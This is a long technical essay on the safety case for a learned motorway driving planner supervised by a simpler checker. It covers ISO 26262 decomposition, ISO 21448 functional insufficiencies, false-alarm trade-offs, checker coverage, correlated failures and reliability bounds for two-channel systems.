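Suppose the planner proposes swerving into the crash barrier on a clear stretch of motorway. The checker rejects the proposal and the fallback stops the car in its lane. Both work as designed, but the car is now stationary in fast traffic. Drivers behind can often react, so the analysts might grade the event S3, E4 and C2. These sum to 9, which gives ASIL C. The planner inherits that level because its mistake is enough to cause the hazard without a second element failing.

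The danger also depends on how often this happens. Let *r* be the number of rejections per hour that lead to a stop, *q* the probability that such a stop ends in a serious crash, and *T* the highest acceptable rate of these crashes. The developer then needs

r × q ≤ T.

TrustMotion suggests that a Level 4 system should fail at most about once in 100 million hours. If the developer uses that figure for *T* and assumes that one stop in 1,000 ends in a serious crash, the fallback must stop the car no more than once in 100,000 hours. Ordinary quality management does not set such a target for the planner. To show that the planner meets it, the developer needs evidence about the network's performance, which the decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary.

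A better fallback would reduce *q*. For example, it could move the car to the hard shoulder, but it would then have to watch the neighbouring lanes and predict what other drivers will do. That would make it more like a second planner, and so harder to develop to ASIL D, though it need not drive as well as the first. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* describes asymmetric redundancy, which preserves the capabilities that matter after a particular fault without duplicating everything.

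The other option is to reduce *r* by giving the car more chances before it has to stop. In some designs that Hanselaar and colleagues survey, the checker sends the planner the reason for rejecting a trajectory so that the planner can generate a new one. Their own Safety Shell chooses between several different driving channels. In simulations it was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more often. Retries are less useful when the checker detects the lorry at the last moment, because the car travels another 18 metres every half second.

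The learned driver can also affect the emergency stop. In a Level 4 example that Stolte and colleagues analyse, the normal driving function calculates an emergency path and a maximum speed for each part of it. After a failure, a separate system called Safe Halt follows that path within those speed limits. If the normal function is a neural planner, the fallback depends on a path calculated by the same component whose command the checker has just rejected. The checker would have to approve each emergency path before the car stores it, and discard it once the traffic has changed.

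### False alarms and the cautious checker

A false alarm exposes people to the risk of a stop without preventing any harm. At 130 km/h, a driver one second behind the car is 36 metres away. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes no harder than the car, they need at least 54 metres to avoid a collision. Needless braking is therefore itself a hazard, and the safety goal against it applies to the checker as well as the planner.

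This goal conflicts with the goal of not hitting the lorry. As with the lidar in falling snow, a checker that intervenes on weaker evidence misses fewer obstacles but stops for more reflections and other false detections. Only better evidence, from better sensors or processing, can reduce both errors together.

Frequent checks make the requirement severe. A checker that judges ten trajectories a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Even if only one decision in a million is a false alarm, it stops the car needlessly about once every 28 hours. To meet the limit of one stop in 100,000 hours, it could make only one such error in 3.6 billion decisions. (The rates that researchers have measured depend heavily on the checker and the test.)

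Designers can require several detections in a row before the checker intervenes. With five detections instead of one, brief errors would seldom stop the car, but it would respond 0.4 seconds later and need about 14 metres more to stop. A reflection that persists for a second would still cause a false alarm. Hanselaar and colleagues report that extra monitoring that compares the planner's and checker's views of the surroundings can reveal problems early, but also triggers the fallback over harmless differences.

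### What the formal proof about false alarms covers

Mehmed and colleagues address false alarms caused by the monitor perceiving the road less precisely than the commander. The monitor may, for example, draw a larger box around a parked car and reject a trajectory that passes it safely. To prevent this, they send the monitor's free space to the commander before it plans. The commander then uses only the space that both have marked as free, so a correct trajectory should always pass the check. An error in the monitor's free space cannot make this shared space larger than the commander's own.

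The proof compares the system with an ideal one that never fails. It uses k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first *k* steps and that whenever it holds for *k* steps in a row, it also holds for the next. As long as the commander works correctly, the checker can therefore withhold the commander's trajectory only if part of the monitor has failed.

The proof treats sensor data, free space and trajectories as abstract symbols, so it does not show how well a particular sensor works. The model also assumes that the final checking block fails only by producing no output and that the monitor's free space reaches the commander in time. Its most demanding assumption is that a working commander and a working monitor always leave some space in which the car can drive. A reflection that appears to block every lane would violate this assumption even if no part of the monitor were broken.

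A smaller ghost no longer causes a rejection, but the commander still has to plan around it. The car may brake or change lanes for an obstacle that does not exist. This is usually safer than an emergency stop, because the commander can take the traffic behind into account. Hanselaar and colleagues agree that merging the free spaces largely prevents ghosts from triggering the fallback. However, they warn that development of the two perception systems may become intertwined.

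When the commander is a learned driver, the guarantee also depends on the network keeping its trajectory inside the shared space. In the model, a trajectory outside that space is a commander failure, and rejecting it is correct. The proof therefore limits false alarms but not the total number of rejections, and the developer still has to show that *r* is low enough.

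## Hazards without a fault: functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448

A planner that misses a lorry or causes too many emergency stops may have no defect. Premise 5 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, including the risk from components that work as built. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so the developer needs ISO 21448 for this part of the premise.

### From triggering condition to harm

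ISO (2022) recognises two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's limited range, that contributes to such behaviour. Neither causes harm until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The performance insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made it misread the sign.

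For the motorway car and the pale trailer, the chain runs as follows:

1. Low sun falls on a pale trailer standing across the lane. This is the triggering condition.
2. The planner's perception handles such scenes badly, which is the functional insufficiency.
3. The planner treats the lane as clear. The standard's term for such an error in one element's output is an output insufficiency.
4. No other component corrects the error, so the car continues at 130 km/h. This is hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle.
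5. The lorry is in the way and the person in the driver's seat is reading, so the car crashes.

A memory fault could cause the same crash, but replacing the chip would fix it. Reinstalling the network would not help, because every car with the same software would fail to detect the trailer in the same light.

The boundary between faults and functional insufficiencies is not always clear. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a cracked lens that lets moisture condense, which combines a hardware fault with an environmental condition. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definition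 of a functional insufficiency depends on it. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

Insufficiencies seem to be more common than faults in test driving. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, analysed more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported in California for 2021 and attributed about five times as many to insufficiencies as to faults. Hanselaar co-wrote both this paper and the Safety Shell paper, so this result is not independent support for the similar ratio there. The team also watched about ten hours of road-test videos and found 71 scenes in which the system's output was wrong. In 62 of these, they judged that a collision or another hazardous situation could have followed if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently. Some of the videos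 came from the developers, who may have selected favourable drives.

### Acceptance criteria instead of an ASIL

ISO 21448 does not use ASILs. According to Putze and colleagues, analysts still consider how severe a hazardous event is and how well people can control it, but they ask only whether each rating is zero, and they leave out exposure. If either rating is zero, they document the evidence for it. Otherwise they must set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is reasonable. Hitting a lorry at motorway speed is rated S3 and C3, so the motorway car needs such a criterion.

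Putze and colleagues found no explanation in the standard for these simplifications and consider them a step backwards from the ASIL. One plausible reason for dropping the ASIL itself is that it determines how rigorously engineers must develop a component, and more rigorous coding would not make a camera work in fog.

The standard suggests several principles for setting the criterion. The new system may have to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, or prevent more harm than it causes. Or the developer may have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or keep it small compared with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. The criterion can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate based on traffic statistics, but Putze and colleagues point out that none of the clauses on risk evaluation requires a number.

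As well as a good average, the standard requires that no known scenario could expose particular road users to an unreasonable risk, so an excellent record with lorries could not compensate for a known danger to motorcyclists. Developers can therefore set limits on hazardous behaviour under particular conditions, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes. *When and How Severely* (2026) applies this idea to a learned driving model, with sensor noise as the triggering condition. A single noise limit for all six scenarios was too strict for four of them. According to the paper, two disturbances may also cause the same average error in the planned path but differ in how often they cause severe errors.

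To show that the car meets its acceptance criterion, the developer sets validation targets, such as a number of test hours without a certain hazardous behaviour. An annex to ISO 21448 derives them by breaking down the accepted rate of harm, *A*:

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

*R* is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs where it can cause harm, that the people involved then cannot control the situation, and that severe harm results. In the earlier example of needless stops, their product is the 1-in-1,000 chance that a stop ends in a serious crash, and *R* is limited to one stop in 100,000 hours.

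If these stops occur at random and at a constant average rate, the developer can support the claim by testing for −ln(α)/R hours without one, where α is the highest probability the developer will accept of passing a car that exceeds the limit. For α = 5%, the test takes about 300,000 hours, or 3,000 hours for each of 100 cars. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that the standard does not prescribe a confidence level (1 − α) and that its own example uses 67%. At that level, the test would take only about 110,000 hours, but a car exactly at the limit would pass one time in three.

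Putze and colleagues object that the annex considers only one route to the harm. In their example, plates of ice lie on the roof of a lorry. A car that has difficulty detecting them may follow too closely, or its specification may include an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for when they fall. Either insufficiency can end with ice hitting the car, so the developer has to add up the contributions:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

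The sum runs over all known combinations of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E* that can lead to the harm *H*. The learned driver affects these probabilities even when the checker never intervenes. For example, a planner that often stays behind lorries will encounter falling ice more often. A developer who retrains the planner therefore has to justify any probabilities carried over from the old version.

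### Scenarios nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The pale trailer in low sun starts out as unknown and hazardous. The scenario becomes known when a test car misses such a trailer, and it is no longer hazardous once engineers have changed the car to handle it. The developer has to continue this work until the risk from the remaining hazardous scenarios, including the unknown ones, is acceptable. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but sets no numerical limits on the number or probability of remaining hazardous scenarios.

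A checker can reduce the risk from unknown scenarios. A caravan lying on its side may be missing from the planner's training data, but a lidar check based on geometry needs no examples of caravans. The checker rejects the planned path through the caravan, and the car stops safely. If the car records the rejection, engineers can add the caravan to their known scenarios. These records would support the field monitoring that ISO 21448 requires after release, but they would not reveal any obstacle that the planner and the checker both missed.

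### Why a QM rating does not end the safety work

A QM rating does not exempt the learned driver from safety work under ISO 21448. QM is a rating under ISO 26262 and concerns only malfunctions. ISO 21448 has no QM class, and its clause 7 specifically includes potential insufficiencies in planning algorithms.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm challenge the same inference in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They refer to case studies but work through only one hazard in detail. It involves a Level 2 function that allows hands-off driving only on motorways, and QM-rated perception software that helps determine whether the car is on one. In their example, the car is on a similar road near a motorway, but the system places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, which the driver accepts. An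 incorrect trajectory then takes the car out of its lane and into another vehicle or object.

They evaluated this hazard under both standards. For ISO 26262 they rated it S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and give QM. For ISO 21448 they kept S2 and C2, and because neither is zero, the developer must assess the residual risk. The results differ because only the ISO 26262 rating includes exposure. If the situation were very frequent (E4), the sum would be 8, giving ASIL B. A hazard rated QM because its situation is uncommon can therefore still require assessment under ISO 21448.

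Abbaspour and colleagues then traced the possible causes, which include a hidden flaw in what the network has learned. To reduce the risk, they require the car to confirm its location by diverse sensing methods.

The example refutes the inference, but it does not show how dangerous such components are in practice. It includes no test data, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. Their illustrative figures would allow the software to misclassify the road once in ten hours, but their example target for residual risk is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours of driving covers 1,000 kilometres, so 999 out of 1,000 errors would have to be harmless. The paper gives no evidence that they would be. It is also inconsistent about whether an assessment is necessary when either severity or controllability is above zero, or only when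 both are. Under the procedure that Putze and colleagues describe, both must be.

The QM rating in this example comes directly from the hazard analysis, whereas the motorway planner would get QM(D) from the decomposition of an ASIL D requirement. The inference is even weaker for the planner, because the hazard is a fatal crash that nobody in the car can prevent, and QM(D) means only that another component has to meet the ASIL.

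### What a checker can count for

ISO 21448 allows developers to rely on a checker. Fu, Seemann and colleagues report that the standard's system-level measures include monitoring, redundancy and diversity. The acceptance criterion concerns harm caused by the vehicle's behaviour, so a mediocre planner with an excellent checker could in principle meet it. But the standard has no equivalent of the permitted ASIL splits, so developers can rely on the checker only to the extent that evidence shows it makes the vehicle safer.

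The standard's definitions help describe what the checker must achieve. A single-point functional insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour once something triggers it, while a multiple-point one does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. Without a checker, the planner's difficulty with pale trailers is a single-point insufficiency. A checker with its own lidar can make it a multiple-point one, because the lidar would have to miss the trailer too.

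These definitions leave out a mixed case, in which the planner misses the trailer while the checker has a fault. If one team analyses faults assuming the planner drives well, and another analyses insufficiencies assuming the checker is intact, neither will find this crash. Someone therefore has to examine the causes covered by the two standards together.

Redundancy lowers the validation targets only if each channel can perform the function alone and the channels share no insufficiency, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains.

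A checker can have functional insufficiencies even if all its software meets ASIL D. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) demonstrates that they also occur without machine learning, in a conventional planner that calculates its path from a mathematical model. In the motorway car, a checker that assumes every vehicle will keep its present velocity has an insufficiency of specification, and the lorry about to run out of slip road is a triggering condition for it. The ice on the lorry's roof could expose another gap, because a rule about the distance to the lorry does not cover what might fall off it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that monitors can fail because of out-of-date information or wrong thresholds.

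Sometimes the checker and the planner share a sensor limit. Dense fog, for example, degrades both lidar and cameras. The planner's weakness still counts as a multiple-point insufficiency, because the definition allows a single triggering condition to activate all the insufficiencies involved. In fog, however, the car has no more protection than if the weakness were single-point.

If a supplier develops the checker without knowing the whole car, ISO 21448 lets the supplier make assumptions about how the carmaker will use it. The supplier derives the likely insufficiencies, and how often each may occur, from these assumptions. The carmaker must then show that the assumptions hold for the vehicle. For example, a checker designed for clear air and 80 km/h would need a new safety argument before it could supervise a car at 130 km/h.

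### Switching to a system that copes

To deal with insufficiencies, Fu, Seemann and colleagues propose instead giving the car several complete driving systems, or channels, with different weaknesses, and switching to one that can handle the current scene. To find out whether such systems fail at different times, they tested Baidu's Apollo 5.0, Autoware.Auto and openpilot at a simulated crossroads. Across 11 traffic scenarios, all in clear weather, they recorded 42 output insufficiencies: 9 in Apollo, 9 in Autoware.Auto and 24 in openpilot. In one scenario Apollo, the most capable of the three, detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, whereas Autoware.Auto detected the same cyclist on reaching the junction.

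The proposed Daruma design tests each channel's trajectory against every channel's picture of the surroundings. With three channels this gives nine combinations, some of which may reveal a danger that the driving channel has missed. The software turns the results into a safety score for each channel, and an arbiter uses these scores to choose which one drives. Simple majority voting could be dangerous. In one illustration, two channels that plan to drive on would outvote the third, which plans to stop for a child.

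The experiment did not test this cross-channel analysis or the switching. A script drove the car while the three systems ran one after another on the same scenes. The comparison was also uneven, because the Autoware.Auto version was for parking and openpilot was for highways. The results support the hypothesis that different systems can fail at different moments, but they do not show that an arbiter could recognise in time which system was right. Fu, Seemann and colleagues leave that to future simulations and road tests. Switching also cannot help in a scene where every channel fails.

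### When a checker covers faults and insufficiencies alike

Supporters of a checker can reply that it does not need to distinguish faults from insufficiencies. It tests the proposed trajectory, and a path into the lorry is unacceptable whether a faulty chip or a pale trailer led to it. Fu, Seemann and colleagues accept part of this reply. They discuss two published algorithms, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and Safety Force Field, which pass on only commands that stay within a safety envelope. These can prevent some hazards caused by insufficiencies in the planner without identifying those insufficiencies.

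The checker can prevent a hazard caused by the planner's functional insufficiency if its rule covers the hazardous behaviour, its inputs are correct under the triggering condition, and a safe response is still possible. These conditions can all hold when the planner overlooks a pale trailer in clear air within range of the checker's lidar. The developer then does not have to list every kind of vehicle that the planner might overlook.

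Developers can extend the reply to more situations by restricting the function, which ISO 21448 also recognises as a measure, but each restriction makes the function less useful. For example, they could limit the car to about 82 km/h, the speed that the earlier lidar's guaranteed range permits. They could also prohibit automated driving in fog, provided the car can recognise fog reliably.

The cause of a bad trajectory can still affect whether the checker blocks it. A random memory fault can occur on any road, including the many easy stretches where the checker works well. A functional insufficiency produces a bad trajectory only under its triggering conditions, such as fog or an unusual load, which may also be difficult for the checker. A checker that blocks nearly every trajectory corrupted by an artificial fault on a clear test track may therefore block a much smaller share of the dangerous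 trajectories that the planner produces in bad weather.

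## How much risk a checker removes: coverage and correlated failures

Premise 5 requires an accident rate, which the developer has to estimate separately because decomposition alone does not provide one. Two cars with equally rigorous ASIL D checkers can still crash at very different rates, because one planner may make more dangerous proposals than the other, or make them where its checker is weak.

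### The coverage formula

The natural starting point is

accident rate = rate of dangerous proposals × (1 − coverage).

Coverage is the share of the learned driver's dangerous failures that the checker detects and averts. If the motorway car's planner proposes a fatal trajectory once in 10,000 hours and the coverage is 99.99%, the car crashes once in 100 million hours. That would meet the Level 4 target that TrustMotion suggests.

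A checker reduces risk only if it detects a failure while the system can still recover. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for learned robot controllers and found that each one raised its alarm after the last chance to recover in more than half of the episodes where it could compare the two times. That chance often passed early in the episode.

The formula is attractive because it saves so much testing. To support a rate of one crash in 100 million hours directly, at 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300 million hours of driving without a crash. Supporting the two factors separately appears to require only about 30,000 hours in which the planner makes no dangerous proposal, and a test in which the checker averts 30,000 dangerous proposals without missing one. After retraining the planner, the developer would only have to measure the first factor again.

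Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory" because coverage depends on the planner. A planner that makes one dangerous proposal every 10,000 hours would need 300 million hours to produce 30,000 of them, so the developer has to create them artificially, for example by injecting faults. The measured coverage may then not carry over to real failures, or from one planner to another. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, point out that two components can respond differently to the same situation, so the checker may have a different mix of outputs to judge.

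Suppose a checker averts 99.9% of the planner's dangerous failures in clear air but only 50% in fog. Over 10 million hours, three versions of a planner might give these results:

| Planner | Dangerous proposals in clear air | Dangerous proposals in fog | Crashes | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 990 | 10 | 6.0 | 99.4% |
| Version 2 | 99 | 10 | 5.1 | 95.3% |
| Version 3 | 99 | 15 | 7.6 | 93.3% |

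Version 2 makes about a ninth as many dangerous proposals as version 1, but the monitored car crashes almost as often. All the improvement is in clear air, where the checker was already preventing nearly every crash. Version 3 is also much safer than version 1 without the checker, but it makes a few more mistakes in fog, and the monitored car crashes more often than with version 1. A developer who applied version 1's coverage to version 3 would expect 0.7 crashes instead of 7.6.

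### When both find the same situations hard

A related shortcut is to multiply the probability that the planner fails by the probability that the checker fails. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the term that this leaves out:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB).

Let θA(x) and θB(x) be the probabilities that the planner A and the checker B fail in situation x. Suppose that they fail independently within any one situation, so that both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). The overall probability that both fail is the average of this product over all situations. This equals the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of θA and θB, which is positive if the planner and checker tend to be more likely to fail in the same situations.

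The extra term can be much larger than the product. Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, that the planner and the checker each fail independently in a tenth of those, and that neither fails elsewhere. Each then fails in one situation out of 1,000, and multiplying those two rates gives one joint failure in a million. The true figure is 1% × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. In terms of coverage, the checker handles 99.9% of all situations correctly but only 90% of those in which the planner fails.

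If the checker were strong where the planner is weak, the covariance would be negative and the pair would do better than the product of their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby generally expect positive dependence, and note that assessors typically do not know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) likewise holds that the correlation between failures largely determines how much diverse design helps.

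Engineers know this problem well from systems that run two or more versions of the same program. Popov and Strigini observe that engineers are seldom as sceptical about checkers, perhaps because a checker is simpler and does a different job. Their analysis shows that the problem affects checkers too, in a somewhat subtler way.

### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

One way to avoid the covariance suits a very simple checker. It grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The assessors instead required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions on which the reactor needs shutting down). A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, and one could conceivably claim that its design was faultless.

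Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the two channels with different kinds of probability. For the complex channel A, they use the probability pA that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For the simple channel B, they use the probability pB that it is not perfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The derivation is short:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
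2. A perfect B never fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed property of the finished product and is the same on every demand. Once pA is known, learning that B is imperfect reveals nothing about whether A will fail on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

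P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The covariance arose because a failure of B suggests that the present situation is hard, and A is more likely to fail in hard situations. Knowing only that B has a fault somewhere does not suggest that the situation is hard.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the accident rate when a checker monitors a continuously operating component. If the planner makes one fatal proposal in 10,000 hours and the checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the accident rate is at most one in 10 million hours. Meeting the motorway car's target of one in 100 million hours would require a 1 in 10,000 chance of imperfection. This is the lowest value in the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible, which starts at 1 in 100.

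This bound is the best mathematical support for the decomposition argument, but it depends on the planner's failure rate. If the developer knows nothing about that rate, the bound gives no accident rate, and the label QM(D) does not provide the planner's rate. Aircraft guidelines that Littlewood and Rushby cite are more cautious than ISO 26262. They suggest that a system needing the highest assurance, Level A, can combine a Level A monitor with an operational channel at Level C, a middle level, whereas ISO 26262 lets the supervised element drop to QM.

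The bound is also an average over two different outcomes. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the checker will most probably never let a fatal proposal through. If it is imperfect, however, it might stop none of them. Every car in the fleet runs the same checker, so the bad outcome would affect them all at once.

### What "perfect" means

A perfect channel never fails critically, however long it operates. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish this from correctness, which engineers judge against detailed requirements that may be wrong. A checker can have a valid proof and still be imperfect, as with the proof that used the distance to a lorry's rear wheels. A valid proof makes perfection more likely, as do a simple design and tests without failures. A single failure in the final tests shows that the channel is not perfect, and the developer has to replace it.

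Some causes can defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. For a protection system with two channels, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these and assume that the system then certainly fails:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

With C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so improving either channel could at best halve the total. Assessors may not accept a much smaller C. British nuclear guidance, for example, recommends going no lower than 1 in 100,000 for common causes.

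Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about a monitor because its designers can take its rules directly from the safety case instead of from the supervised component's requirements. They then drop C but add M₁, the failure rate of mechanisms that the monitor and the component share, such as sensors. For the motorway car, M₁ would have to stay well below one failure per 100 million hours.

### Needless interventions

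Littlewood and Rushby add the risk from needless interventions to the risk from missed dangers:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + fA × pB₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + g × pB₂).

The losses from a missed danger and a needless intervention are c₁ and c₂, and the probabilities that the checker is imperfect with respect to each are pB₁ and pB₂. The planner's failure rate is fA, and g is the rate at which an imperfect checker would intervene needlessly. M₂ covers needless interventions that arise from shared mechanisms.

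The second half contains no fA, so a good planner does not reduce it. For the motorway car, one needless stop in 100,000 hours would be acceptable. If testing showed that even an imperfect checker would stop the car needlessly at most once in 1,000 hours, a 1-in-100 chance that the checker is imperfect would be low enough to meet that limit, provided M₂ were negligible.

Trying to suppress false alarms can make a checker useless. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The computer managing the fuel was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. An independent unit also monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers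 normally had better data.

### Uncertain assessors and quasi-perfect checkers

Using the product pA × pB means assuming that the assessor knows both numbers. In practice, the assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. For example, if A fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and therefore trust B less.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a bound that holds however the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB are linked. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

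The remaining doubt can greatly increase the expected failure probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, consider an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and equally confident that pB is below 1 in 100. If the assessor can place no limits on pA and pB in the other 5%, the system might always fail there, and the expected failure probability can be as high as about 5%. If the assessor is also certain that pA is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and pB no worse than 1 in 10, the bound falls to about 5 in a million. Firm limits on the planner's worst-case failure probability are therefore very valuable, and they can come only from evidence about the planner.

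Zhao and colleagues also relax the demand for perfection. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below some tiny value ε, chosen so that failures are unlikely during the whole life of the system. If pB now stands for the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

Their example is a reactor protection system that faces about 100 demands in 50 years. Being 99% sure that it will not fail requires an ε of about 1 in 10,000. If a million cars each drive 5,000 hours, with one fatal proposal per 10,000 hours, their checkers would face 500,000 demands, and the same confidence would require an ε of about 1 in 50 million.

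Tests without failures can raise confidence in quasi-perfection, but slowly. In one example, Zhao and colleagues set ε to 1 in a million and start from at least a 22% chance of perfection. The upper bound on the chance that the channel is not quasi-perfect is still 74% after 100,000 successful demands, and drops to about 0.01% after 10 million. For a driving checker, each demand would be a realistic dangerous proposal, so tests alone are unlikely to establish quasi-perfection.

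### Can a checker with fallible sensors qualify?

A neural network is a poor candidate for the perfect channel. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) considers it unlikely that a network can achieve "possible perfection", given how many attacks can fool one, and relies on a runtime monitor for the guarantee. But a driving monitor depends on sensors for its information about the road.

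Littlewood and Rushby argue that assessors should measure how well sensor readings represent the world in terms of reliability, not perfection, because the match is better on some occasions than others. Their example is American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the data were correct. The monitor worked as specified, but its rule was a poor indicator of a data fault.

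The motorway car's checker therefore has two parts that need different treatment. Its code, which compares distances with a stopping formula, can plausibly be perfect. Its sensing cannot. Let *m* be the probability that the sensing misleads the checker when the planner has made a fatal proposal. Since a crash requires either misleading data or imperfect code,

accident rate ≤ fA × (m + pB).

If pB is 1 in 10,000 and *m* is 1 in 100, the accident rate depends almost entirely on *m*, so further proofs about the code would barely reduce it. The term *m* also reintroduces the covariance, because low sun or fog that misleads the planner may mislead the checker too.

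Another approach measures the monitor like any other sensor. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns radio networks, describes earlier work by Kaczmarek that bounds risk using a monitor's delays and its rates of missed dangers and false alarms. The bound applies only to random errors that can be characterised, so it does not cover an attacker who tampers with the monitor's inputs. In driving, engineers must also measure the miss rate on the kinds of failure that the current planner produces.

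Better software cannot overcome missing information. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for any checker that must tell two similar-looking situations apart. Suppose that driving on is safe in one and fatal in the other. Let β be the probability that the checker rejects driving on when it is safe, and α the probability that it accepts driving on when it is fatal. Let δ measure how well the available data distinguish the situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Then

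α + β + δ ≥ 1.

For example, an empty road and a black lorry that absorbs the laser may produce the same lidar data, so δ is 0. A checker that relies on the lidar and approves driving on 99% of such empty roads must also approve at least 99% of drives into such a lorry. Collecting more of the same data does not help. The developer could add a sensor that distinguishes the two cases, such as radar, or keep the car out of places where the ambiguity can occur. Otherwise, the checker must permit only actions that are safe in both cases, so the car would slow down even when the road is empty.

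### A safer network in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether coverage changes as a network learns. They trained an end-to-end network to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. The same safety monitor supervised all five versions. It used its own lidar and no machine learning. It estimated the relative speed of objects ahead from two successive measurements and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close.

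Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. At the lightest level, the town had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The researchers first ran every trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then repeated the recorded actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Otherwise an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. Coverage was the number of crashes that the monitor prevented, divided by the number that happened without it:

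| Traffic | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| More pedestrians | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| More vehicles | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| More of both | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |

The network itself became much safer over the same training, though not steadily. In the lightest traffic without the monitor, it crashed 0.95 times per kilometre at stage 1, 0.50 times at stage 2, 0.66 times at stage 3 and 0.29 times at stage 5. According to Terrosi and colleagues, coverage fell because the network had learned to handle many situations in which the monitor used to help, and a larger share of the remaining situations were too hard for the monitor.

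Stages 2 and 5 were the two safest networks, and comparing them gives the most important result:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, stage 2 → stage 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stage 2 → stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| More vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

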